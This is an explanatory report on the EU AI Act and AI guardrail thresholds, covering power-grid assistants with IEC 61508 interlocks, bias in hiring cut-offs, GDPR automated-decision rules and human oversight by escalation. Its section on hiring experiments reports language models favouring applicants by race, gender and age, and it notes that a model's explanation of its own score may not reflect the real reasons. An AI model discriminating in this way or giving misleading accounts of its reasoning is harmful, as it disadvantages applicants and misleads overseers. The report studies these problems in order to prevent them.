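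The assistant would probably become high-risk too, because the Commission assesses linked components as a single system. If the assistant's stated purpose is efficiency, the Commission's narrow reading might leave it outside the high-risk category until the company adds a guardrail for safety. This could give companies an incentive to leave the guardrail out so that they avoid the high-risk duties.

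Article 6(1b) removes most of that incentive. If an assistant can send dangerous commands without a guardrail, its own failure would endanger people, so it should be high-risk either way. This is a good reason to prefer the broader reading of the definition.

### Categories that come with failure rates

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a boiler when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and each corresponds to a range of failure rates. The measure depends on how often the safety function has to act. In low-demand mode, where the function has to act no more than once a year, the measure is the average probability that it fails when needed. In high-demand or continuous mode, the measure is the average number of dangerous failures per hour.

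| Level | Low demand: probability of failure when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers assign a level by working out how much a safety function has to reduce a particular risk. Suppose the grid has an interlock, a simple device that refuses to switch on any line registered as under repair:

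1. The engineers identify the hazard, which is a command that switches on a line while a crew is working on it.
2. They estimate how often such a command would reach the interlock, say once in two years, or 0.5 times a year.
3. They decide how often the harmful event may happen, say once in 1,000 years, or 0.001 times a year.
4. They divide the second figure by the first. The interlock may fail on at most 0.002 of these occasions, which puts it in SIL 2.

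Engineers also use risk graphs and other methods, and they may consider how likely anyone is to be in danger. The standard does not fix the level for each industry. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, a draft of the next edition, leaves that choice to people who know the sector in detail.

The AI Act puts a water pressure monitor in the high-risk category because of its purpose, whether its failure would endanger ten people or a million. Engineers assign SILs according to how much risk reduction is needed, so they could give those two monitors different levels. Even under IEC 61508, someone still has to judge how much risk is acceptable and choose the figure of once in 1,000 years.

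### Why a learned guardrail is hard to place

A guardrail that misses 1% of dangerous commands falls in SIL 1 if the assistant issues a dangerous command once a year or less. If the assistant issues one a week, the guardrail is in high-demand mode and misses 0.52 a year, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is six times the limit for SIL 1. To meet that limit, the guardrail could miss only about 1 dangerous command in 600. A new version of the assistant that issued dangerous commands more often could therefore put the guardrail outside its SIL, even if the guardrail and its threshold stayed the same.

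A SIL requires more than a low failure rate. Hardware can fail at random, but software tends to fail every time the same conditions recur. IEC 61508 therefore also requires particular methods for specifying, developing and checking software, with stricter requirements at higher levels. A learned guardrail has no line-by-line logic for engineers to check in this way, and testing alone is a poor substitute when the required failure rate is very low.

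Deciding which failures count as dangerous is also a problem. An unnecessary boiler shutdown is usually a nuisance, so engineers can treat it as a safe failure and leave it out of the SIL calculation. But if a guardrail on a power grid blocks a command unnecessarily, that could be the dangerous failure. Raising the threshold would reduce these blocks but let more dangerous commands through, so a test at one setting is little evidence of how the guardrail would perform at another.

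Research on AI in infrastructure offers little evidence to build on. *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (Conti, Perinello and Salviati, 2026) reviews 35 studies of language models and related AI in transport. In 25 of them, the model helped to make decisions or predictions. Only six studies included reliability measures, and only one had a risk management system, which was partial. The lack of reliability measures is more worrying than the lack of legal paperwork, which is unsurprising because these were research projects rather than products and many would not be high-risk under the Commission's draft.

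The standards bodies are trying to fill the gap. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and voting on the third edition of its first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC (2026). The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects the new edition in early 2027. It will refer to three classes of AI technology:

- Class I is AI that engineers can develop and check with existing safety standards.
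- Class II is AI for which they need additional methods.
- Class III is AI for which no known set of methods is sufficient.

In the draft published by BSI, the standard covers class I directly but class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification on AI and functional safety. For class III, a SIL can apply only to the hardware that runs the software. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 3*, the draft on software, lists all three classes without this distinction, so the final texts need to be consistent. A guardrail built on a large neural network seems unlikely to be in class I.

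The separate specification was also unfinished in the spring. The comment period for its third part, which contains examples, closed on 10 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. For now, engineers have the guidance in ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Even a guardrail that met IEC 61508 would not automatically satisfy the AI Act. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) notes that the standard is not harmonised under any EU directive, and meeting it does not give a presumption of conformity with the Act.

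### Putting a conventional interlock behind the guardrail

The simplest solution may be not to require the guardrail to meet a safety integrity level (SIL). DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of the first part of ISO/IEC TS 22440, covers the use of non-AI safety functions to keep an AI system safe. The interlock could serve as that safety function for the grid assistant.

Suppose the assistant tries to switch on a line under repair once a week, and the guardrail stops 99% of these commands. About one command every two years then reaches the interlock, which is the rate used in the SIL calculation above. If the interlock fails to stop 0.2% of those commands, a crew is in danger about once in 960 years, compared with about once in ten years without the guardrail. A guardrail that falls far short of SIL 2 can still make the whole system much safer.

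But the calculation depends on the guardrail's detection rate. If it fell from 99% to 90%, a crew would be in danger about once in 96 years, roughly ten times the permitted rate. The engineers would have to either monitor the detection rate closely or design the interlock as if the guardrail did not exist. They would also have to check that the guardrail and the interlock fail independently. If both rely on the same register of repairs and someone forgets to enter a line, both will let the command through.

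### When blocking is the dangerous choice

A robot arm can usually stop safely, so its controller can stop it whenever the right action is uncertain. A power grid has no equivalent safe stop, because supply has to match demand at every moment and a fault can spread while a blocked command waits for review.

The cost rule shows how much this matters. In the table, a command is wrong if the operator would be better off without it. The guardrail should block a command when the probability that it is wrong exceeds the threshold. The costs are invented.

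| Command | Cost of wrongly blocking it | Cost of wrongly allowing it | Threshold | Fallback if blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on a repaired line | 1 (customers wait longer) | 9,999 (a worker may die) | 0.0001 | Leave the line off |
| Change a transformer's voltage to save energy | 1 (some energy lost) | 999 (damaged equipment) | 0.001 | Keep the present voltage |
| Disconnect an overheating line | 500 (fire or wider failure) | 500 (other lines overload) | 0.5 | Protective relay, then an operator |
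| Disconnect some customers to prevent a general blackout | 900 (a much larger blackout) | 100 (a needless local outage) | 0.9 | Conventional automatic disconnection |

A single threshold of 0.001 would suit the voltage change but could be disastrous in an emergency, because it would block an order to disconnect customers even when the order was 99.8% likely to be right. A threshold of 0.9 would suit that order but let through a command that had an 89% chance of killing a worker. The guardrail's threshold therefore has to depend on the kind of command it is scoring. The repaired line requires a threshold too low for any realistic calibration test to support, so the interlock is a better tool there.

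The average false alarm rate can hide how often a guardrail blocks protective commands. Suppose the assistant sends 3,000 correct commands a month, 30 of which are protective, and the guardrail wrongly blocks 2% of each kind. It blocks about seven protective commands a year. But emergencies are rare, so the calibration data probably contains few of them, and an emergency command may get a high risk score because it is unusual. If the guardrail wrongly blocks 20% of protective commands, it blocks 72 a year, yet the overall false alarm rate is still only about 2.2%. The provider would have to test protective commands separately, probably in a simulator, because it can't cause blackouts to collect data.

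The fallback also has to work in the time available. An operator might have several minutes to deal with an overheating line, so escalating a doubtful command to them could be reasonable, provided they are paying attention. Preventing a general blackout may require action within seconds, and escalating a command would then have the same effect as blocking it, because the operator couldn't respond in time. The conventional system therefore has to be able to act without the guardrail's approval.

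The provider also needs a rule for when the guardrail crashes or takes too long. The system can either block every command or let every command through. Blocking is sensible for switching on a repaired line, but letting the command through may be better for emergency disconnection. This choice could matter more than whether the threshold is 0.5 or 0.6, and the guardrail's accuracy figures would not reflect it.

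### How the law differs for infrastructure

Three rules in the AI Act treat critical infrastructure differently from most other high-risk uses. One of them, Article 27, requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to assess how certain high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before using them, but it exempts critical infrastructure systems (Annex III, point 2). Article 27 therefore doesn't require anyone to examine whether the grid assistant cuts off poorer districts first, or people who depend on medical equipment at home. The provider still has to consider risks to fundamental rights under Article 9.

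Article 49(5) also requires registration at national level instead of in the EU database. This probably makes it harder for attackers to find out which software runs a country's grid, but researchers and customers can learn less too.

The third difference is the deadline for reporting incidents under Article 73, which is two days instead of the usual 15 for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists the Commission's guidance on reporting serious incidents as a draft.

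Other duties are the same as for the CV assistant. The provider of a system under point 2 can likewise assess its own compliance, unless product-safety law requires otherwise. This is a weak check on software that could cause a blackout. According to the IEC, the new edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on how independent the people who carry out safety checks must be.

The EU's Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive requires member states to identify critical entities, which are organisations whose failure would seriously disrupt essential services. Most of these entities must assess their risks and strengthen their resilience. Under the European Commission's draft, an infrastructure system is high-risk only if a critical entity uses it. The same assistant with the same guardrail could therefore be high-risk at a national grid operator but not at a small local one.

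This is awkward for the provider, which has to classify the assistant before selling it and may not know which customers are critical entities. According to the Commission, a provider can choose to meet the high-risk requirements for all customers, and a critical entity can demand compliance in its contract without disclosing its status. A provider that wants to sell to large grid operators would be wise to meet the requirements from the start. The draft also excludes AI in the nuclear parts of power plants, which other laws cover.

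The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main law on the cybersecurity of important organisations, applies to all critical entities and requires them to manage security risks, including those from their suppliers. A filter that only detects hackers' instructions to the grid assistant may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, but the operator still has to consider it under NIS2. The same goes for access to the guardrail's settings, because an attacker who can raise the threshold to 1 doesn't need to disguise their instructions.

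Neither directive sets a threshold, but both shorten the time in which the operator has to understand what happened. Suppose an attacker changes the threshold and causes a large blackout:

| Law | Who reports | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Grid operator | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notification within 72 hours |
| CER Directive | Grid operator | Initial notification within 24 hours |
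| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of the assistant | Two days, if the disruption is serious and irreversible |

These periods start when the organisation concerned becomes aware of the incident. The first reports can be incomplete, but the operator and the provider will both need to know which commands the guardrail blocked, at what threshold, and who last changed it. They should keep a copy of the logs that record this somewhere that does not depend on the grid they are trying to restore.

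## What would thresholds have to do in hiring and management?

In hiring and management, a threshold would have to limit mistakes about individuals without putting women, older people or ethnic minorities at a disadvantage. A cut-off score can easily meet only one of these requirements. Neither the AI Act nor EU discrimination law sets a numerical limit on differences between groups. A guardrail that checks one output at a time cannot detect such differences.

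The CV assistant's threshold of 0.8 determines whether an answer reaches the recruiter. Suppose the assistant also gives each applicant a suitability score from 0 to 1, and the employer interviews only those who score at least 0.6. This hiring cut-off applies to applicants instead of answers and raises most of the problems below.

### What point 4 of Annex III covers

Point 4 covers recruitment, task allocation based on behaviour or personal traits, the monitoring and evaluation of workers, and decisions on working terms, promotion and dismissal. The European Commission's draft guidelines apply it to freelancers and platform workers as well as employees. The table's examples come from the draft.

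| Activity | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Ranking the "top 5 candidates" | Helping a candidate tailor their own CV |
| Pay and other terms | Cutting drivers' pay when passengers rate them poorly | Booking desks in a shared office |
| Dismissal | Closing a tutor's account after low ratings | Reminding a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to end |
| Allocating tasks | Giving the best shifts to workers who rarely decline one | Assigning work by availability or forklift permit |
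| Monitoring | Rating couriers on deliveries per hour | Alerting only the responsible employee to a misrouted parcel |

Some of these systems have explicit thresholds. The tutoring platform suspends a tutor whose score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, and closes the account if low ratings persist. In another example, an AI system tests whether would-be pilots see well enough to fly passengers. The eyesight threshold follows from what the job requires, but the platform chose its own threshold, and tutors' scores depend on students' ratings, which may be biased.

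Under point 4, the European Commission also counts a decision as the system's if a manager formally makes it but relies significantly on its output.

### The ban on inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices also limit the ban to systems that use such data, and they include job applicants among the people it protects.

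Suppose a video interview tool scores both what applicants say and how excited they sound. Scoring the answers is a high-risk use, while inferring excitement from the voice is illegal. Since no safeguard makes a banned system legal, the provider would have to remove the excitement score, not just give it less weight.

Tiredness does not count as an emotion under the Act. A camera that warns a driver who is falling asleep is therefore outside the ban, but it could be high-risk if the employer also used it to evaluate drivers' performance.

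### Who has to be told, and who can ask why

The Act, in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, gives employers four main duties towards the people affected.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work (Article 26(7)) | Employers | December 2027 |
| Inform people that a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them (Article 26(11)) | All deployers of Annex III systems | December 2027 |
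| Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use (Article 27) | Public bodies and private companies that provide public services | December 2027 |
| Explain a decision on request (Article 86) | Deployers of Annex III systems, except in critical infrastructure | August 2026, at least formally |

A city council that buys the CV assistant therefore has to assess its effect on fundamental rights, but a supermarket chain does not, even if it rejects a hundred times as many applicants. The council must identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them and what it will do if something goes wrong, and report the results to the authority. It also has to update the assessment when any of these change. Raising the hiring cut-off from 0.6 to 0.7 could well change the risks enough to require an update.

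Article 86 covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must explain the AI system's role and the "main elements of the decision". An employer that rejected everyone who scored below 0.6 could hardly explain the decision without mentioning that cut-off. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone until December 2027 the rules that define high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether applicants can use this right before then.

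These are minimum rules. Article 2(11) lets member states and collective agreements give workers stronger protection, so a works agreement could require an employer to disclose its cut-off, or could even set a limit on it.

### One cut-off, two groups

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two ethnic groups apply for jobs at a large employer. With a cut-off of 0.6, 300 applicants from group A get an interview and 210 from group B. The pass rates are 30% and 21%, a ratio of 0.70 (0.21/0.30). If the groups had the same chance of passing, a gap this large would occur less than once in 100,000 times.

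US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for such cases in 1978. Under the four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. A ratio of 0.70 fails this test. The agencies did not treat 0.8 as a strict limit, because a smaller gap can matter when there are many applicants, and a larger gap can be due to chance when there are few.

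The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. Suppose the CV assistant's guardrail withholds 5% of good answers about applicants in group A and 20% of good answers about those in group B. It then releases 95% of good answers for group A and 80% for group B, a ratio of 0.84, which meets the four-fifths rule. But it withholds good answers about group B at four times the rate for group A.

EU law has no equivalent of the 80% figure. Under the equality directives, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that employees needed two years' service to claim unfair dismissal. When the rule began, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it, a ratio of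 0.89. The Court thought this gap did not look considerable, but added that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for a long time. In *CHEZ* (2015), a case on ethnic origin, it held that the disadvantage need not be serious or obvious.

An employer would therefore probably have to justify its cut-off if the ratio were 0.70, and might have to at 0.85 too. It would need evidence that people who score above 0.6 do the job better, and that a lower cut-off or a different test would not serve the employer's purpose as well. The four-fifths rule can be a useful internal warning, but an employer that treats it as a safe limit in Europe takes a legal risk.

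### Why equal treatment can mean two things

The employer might reply that its scores are accurate for both groups. Suppose the assistant gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.1, and both are perfectly calibrated, so in each group 80% of the people who score 0.8 could do the job well, and 10% of those who score 0.1 could.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8, interviewed | 300 | 210 |
| Qualified among them | 240 | 168 |
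| Score 0.1, rejected | 700 | 790 |
| Qualified among them | 70 | 79 |
| Share of all applicants who are qualified | 31% | 24.7% |
| Share of qualified applicants rejected | 23% | 32% |
| Share of unqualified applicants interviewed | 8.7% | 5.6% |

A score of 0.8 means the same in both groups, yet a qualified applicant from group B is much more likely to be rejected. The cause is the difference in base rates, meaning the share of each group that is qualified. Alexandra Chouldechova set out the relationship in 2017:

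f = r/(1 − r) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here f is the share of unqualified applicants who get an interview, r is the base rate (the share of applicants who are qualified), v is the share of interviewees who are qualified, and m is the share of qualified applicants who are rejected. If v is the same in both groups but r differs, f and m cannot both be the same, so at least one of these two kinds of error must be more common in one group.

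Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a more general version in 2016, measuring errors by average scores. If a score is calibrated in each of two groups, the groups cannot have both the same average score for qualified people and the same average score for unqualified people, unless their base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly.

Separate cut-offs for each group do not remove the conflict. To reject only 23% of group B's qualified applicants, the employer would have to interview about 230 more people from that group who scored 0.1. Only 43% of its interviewees from group B would then be qualified, compared with 80% from group A. Choosing a cut-off by ethnic origin would also normally be direct discrimination, which EU law permits only in narrow circumstances. A more accurate score is a better remedy because it reduces both kinds of error.

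Employers rarely know these error rates, because they don't find out how well rejected applicants would have done the job. In their records, "qualified" often means that a manager once hired similar people or rated them highly, so a difference in base rates may result from past discrimination. Calibration against such records would only show that the assistant predicts the managers' judgements well.

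### When a score is already a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts some uses of a cut-off. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

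SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies banks with scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A rejected loan applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held (case C-634/21) that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could use that argument to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, while the bank might lack the information to explain the score.

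The same reasoning seems to apply to hiring. If recruiters never look at anyone below 0.6, the suitability score determines the outcome for those applicants, even if a recruiter clicks "reject". If the software company is responsible under the GDPR for producing the scores, it might then be making automated decisions. The employer would have trouble relying on an exception, since applicants can hardly refuse consent freely and a cut-off is often convenient rather than necessary for a contract. Even where consent or a contract makes the decision lawful, applicants must be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

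The Court did not say what share of decisions must follow a score before the bank "draws strongly" on it. An employer could record how often recruiters interview people below the cut-off, but a low figure would not prove that recruiters draw strongly on the score, because they might have considered those applicants carefully and agreed with it.

Under the AI Act, the CV assistant is high-risk because of its intended purpose, however recruiters use it. Under the SCHUFA test, whether its score is an automated decision depends on how heavily recruiters rely on it in practice. An employer can therefore come under Article 22 by applying the cut-off rigidly, without changing the assistant's risk category.

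A second judgment, in case C-203/22, concerned a mobile phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. In February 2025, the Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The company could meet this duty by showing how far different personal data would have changed the result, but not by merely providing a complex formula. If the company claims the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

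A useful explanation for a rejected applicant might be: "You scored 0.55 and the cut-off was 0.6. With two more years of payroll experience, you would have scored 0.64." The provider can produce this explanation by changing the experience in the CV and running the assistant again. Asking a language model to explain its own score is less reliable, because the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the score.

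### What experiments on hiring models have found

Most recent experiments use a method from labour economics, in which researchers send out applications that differ only in signs of identity, such as the name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models whether to offer applicants a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles for entry-level US jobs, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name in each pair.

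GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points in an earlier field experiment with large US employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most of the later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap in either test. An employer therefore cannot assume which group a model will favour, although the claim that bias has reversed between generations rests on a single older model.

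The direction of the gender bias also depends on the model's task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two genders and six ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. One of the five was a DeepSeek model, although Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women for interviews.

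These CVs differed in wording as well as names, with words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions of 300 CVs the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts. Male-coded wording raised it in all eight cases. Removing names from CVs would therefore not remove the whole difference.

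Telling a model to be fair may not help much either. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias prompts failed once the researchers added realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

Age has received less attention. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten open models choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. They compared each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and behave as they want. The post-trained versions were 3.6% less likely to call back applicants over 45. They also seemed better at matching people's skills to jobs, so someone who tested only accuracy could have concluded that post-training had simply improved the models.

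Post-training also made the models agree more. The share of applicants whom all the models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and among the post-trained models it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. If ten models each rejected half the applicants independently, all ten would reject only about 0.1% of them. Some of the agreement is reasonable, because some applicants suit a job less well. But an applicant whom one employer's model wrongly rejects may be wrongly rejected by the next employer's model too, and no employer could discover this by testing only its own cut-off.

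The three experiments used US names, and the largest gaps came from models that are no longer current. The results are good evidence that providers need to test for bias, but they do not show how large the gaps would be for, say, applicants with Turkish names in Germany.

A gap in percentage points also does not determine whether a system passes the four-fifths rule. If a model selects 30% of one group and 27% of another for interview, the ratio is 0.90, which passes. If a stricter cut-off selects 10% and 7%, the gap is still three points, but the ratio is 0.70, which fails.

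### Why an unfair ranking gets past a content guardrail

Content guardrails check for hate speech, threats, sexual material, instructions for crimes, leaked personal data and similar content. A guardrail might well block "Reject her, because women leave to have children", but it would have no reason to block "Suitability: 0.58".

Suppose the assistant scores the same CV at 0.61 under one name and 0.58 under another. With a hiring cut-off of 0.6, only the first gets an interview. Neither output contains anything offensive, and each might give sensible reasons from the CV. The unfairness is in the difference between the two outputs, which a guardrail that receives one output at a time cannot measure. Raising its threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 would not help. The CV assistant's own guardrail has the same limitation, because it checks whether the CV supports an answer, not whether the assistant would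 have given the same answer about someone else.

The provider can instead run matched CVs through the assistant and compare the results. It would need about 1,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like GPT-3.5's, assuming that the two CVs in a pair get different results as often as they did with GPT-3.5. If the provider compared real applicants and about 30% of them passed, it would need around 7,000 people in each group to detect the same gap.

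Matched CVs do not reveal every kind of discrimination, though. If the assistant marks down career breaks, it may treat a man and a woman with identical CVs equally and still reject more women, because more women have taken time off to care for children. Detecting this requires data on real applicants.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Article 4a lets providers and deployers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. It covers the special categories of data in data protection law, including ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. The European Parliament and Council also extended the article to other AI systems and models. It already applies, so employers do not have to wait until December 2027 to use it.

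Sex and age are not special categories. An employer can therefore compare pass rates for men and women, or for people under 35 and over 45, under the ordinary data protection rules. Article 4a matters for questions about ethnic origin or disability, and it has six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively
- technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and security is state of the art
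- only authorised people have access, with strict controls and documentation
- nobody passes the data to other parties or gives them access
- the employer or provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- its records explain why it needed the data

An employer should probably start with invented CVs, because the first condition of Article 4a rules out using sensitive data where synthetic data would be enough. It could then argue that it cannot tell from invented CVs whether a rule about career breaks or foreign degrees harms its real applicants. Article 4a permits deployers to use sensitive data for this purpose but "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. Article 10 does require providers of high-risk systems to look for it.

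The ban on sharing is a problem for small employers. An employer with 20 applicants from each group might interview six from one and four from the other. The ratio is 0.67, but the difference is only two people and could easily be chance. The software company could learn more by combining results from hundreds of customers, but Article 4a doesn't allow them to send it their applicants' ethnic data. They could send totals instead if nobody could identify individuals from them, which is harder to ensure when the groups are this small.

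## Does sending doubtful cases to a person satisfy the law?

Sending doubtful cases to a person probably does not satisfy the law on its own. The AI Act requires that people can notice when a high-risk system performs unexpectedly and can override its output, though it does not generally require a person to check every output. People who see only the doubtful cases never see the errors the system makes with high confidence. Experiments also suggest that people often fail to correct the errors and bias they do see.

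### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The 2026 amendment did not change it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the CV assistant must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
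- interpret its output correctly
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Article 14's wording on automation bias is weak. A provider must enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, which a page in the manual might do, but the article does not expressly require evidence that they resist it.

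The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. Under Article 26(2), in the text published by Osborne Clarke, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer remains free to organise its own staff, so the Act sets no minimum number of reviewers or time per case.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The logs must identify those people. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

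If each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. The benefit shrinks if the second reviewer can see that the first has already agreed. The rule also doesn't help with matches that the software misses.

### How an escalation threshold works

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) suggests using two thresholds in fields from fraud detection to medical imaging. In hiring, an employer might invite applicants with a suitability score above 0.7, reject those below 0.5, and have a recruiter read the CVs of those in between.

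How many cases to escalate depends on how good the reviewers are. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule that drops the assumption of a perfect reviewer. Review is worthwhile when

q < 1 − r − c/L

An operator should escalate an output to a reviewer when q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the probability that the output is right, r is the probability that the result is still wrong after review, c is the cost of a review and L is the cost of an error. Suppose an error costs 20 times as much as a review. If 5% of results are still wrong after review, the operator should escalate every output with less than a 90% chance of being right. If 20% are still wrong, the threshold falls to 75%. An operator that has never measured its reviewers' errors therefore cannot set this threshold properly.

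Human review can make results worse. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that escalation raises accuracy only if reviewers are more accurate than the system on the escalated cases. In its environmental case study, reviewers needed to be about 93% accurate.

A cautious threshold can also waste a lot of reviewers' time. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) tested a system that classifies surface defects in industrial products, with a confidence threshold of 0.90. The system sent 237 of 270 items to a person, including the only two it had misclassified. Both errors were among the 14 items with confidence below 0.60, so reviewers would have checked the other 223 without finding any errors. Nobody could have known in advance that a lower threshold would catch both errors, but more labelled data can help in choosing a threshold. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), an AI judge passed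 its doubtful cases to GPT-6. When the researchers set the threshold with 384 labelled cases instead of 96, the median share of escalated cases fell from 32% to 13%, and the error rate from 5.2% to 2.9%.

Reviewers don't see errors that fall on the confident side of an escalation threshold. In the earlier example of 100,000 requests a day, the guardrail flags 2,930 items and misses 50 harmful ones. If the service escalates only flagged items, those 50 never reach a reviewer, and hiring more reviewers would not help. The problem is worse if the guardrail is overconfident, as many are.

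### Is reviewing only the doubtful cases enough?

On a lenient reading of Article 14, sending doubtful cases to a person satisfies the law. The article requires people to oversee the system, not to approve each output, and the oversight measures only have to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context. The two-person rule for biometric matches applies "in addition", and it would be odd to add a check on every match if Article 14 already required a person to check every output. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency similarly describes human intervention in every decision cycle as often "not possible or desirable" (AESIA, 2025).

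A practical argument also supports this reading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which targeted escalation detected about 15% more true problems than blanket oversight at the same 1% false alarm rate. Reviewers with too many cases start to skim, so they could find fewer errors if they were required to check everything.

On a strict reading, escalating only doubtful cases does not meet all of Article 14's requirements. A person cannot override an output "in any particular situation" if the system shows them only the cases it flags as doubtful. Overseers must also be able to detect unexpected performance, such as an error made with high confidence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions' use of personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that automated systems often cannot reliably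 assess the limits of their own capabilities. It lists the belief that these systems will hand over unusual cases as a common false assumption about oversight.

The lenient reading seems right that nobody has to approve every output, but escalation alone seems too little, as the strict reading holds. A provider could satisfy both readings by letting overseers open any case and having them check a sample of those the system handled alone. AESIA's guide supports this approach, since it calls for more demanding checks where people can exercise less oversight.

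The draft European standard on human oversight may settle this question. Its contents list, published by DIN, has separate headings for retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention, continuous monitoring and testing for automation bias. DIN says the public comment period ended on 7 October 2026, so the text could still change.

Even if sending doubtful cases to a person satisfied Article 14, the employer that automatically rejects everyone scoring below 0.5 could still breach the GDPR's limits on automated decisions, which the EU Court of Justice interpreted broadly in SCHUFA.

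### Staffing the queue

Reviewing 2,930 flagged items a day at three minutes each takes about 147 hours, a full day's work for about 18 reviewers. A service that runs all week would need about 26 people working five days each, before allowing for holidays. Halving the time per item would halve the staff, but reviewers would probably make more mistakes. The table uses invented error rates, with reviewers wrongly releasing 5% of the harmful items at three minutes each and 15% at half that time.

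| Per day | 3 minutes per item | 1.5 minutes per item |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | 147 hours | 73 hours |
| Reviewers on duty | 18 | 9 |
| Harmful items missed by the guardrail | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful items released by reviewers | 48 | 143 |
| All harmful items that get through | 98 | 193 |

With these figures, saving nine reviewers a day roughly doubles the number of harmful items that get through.

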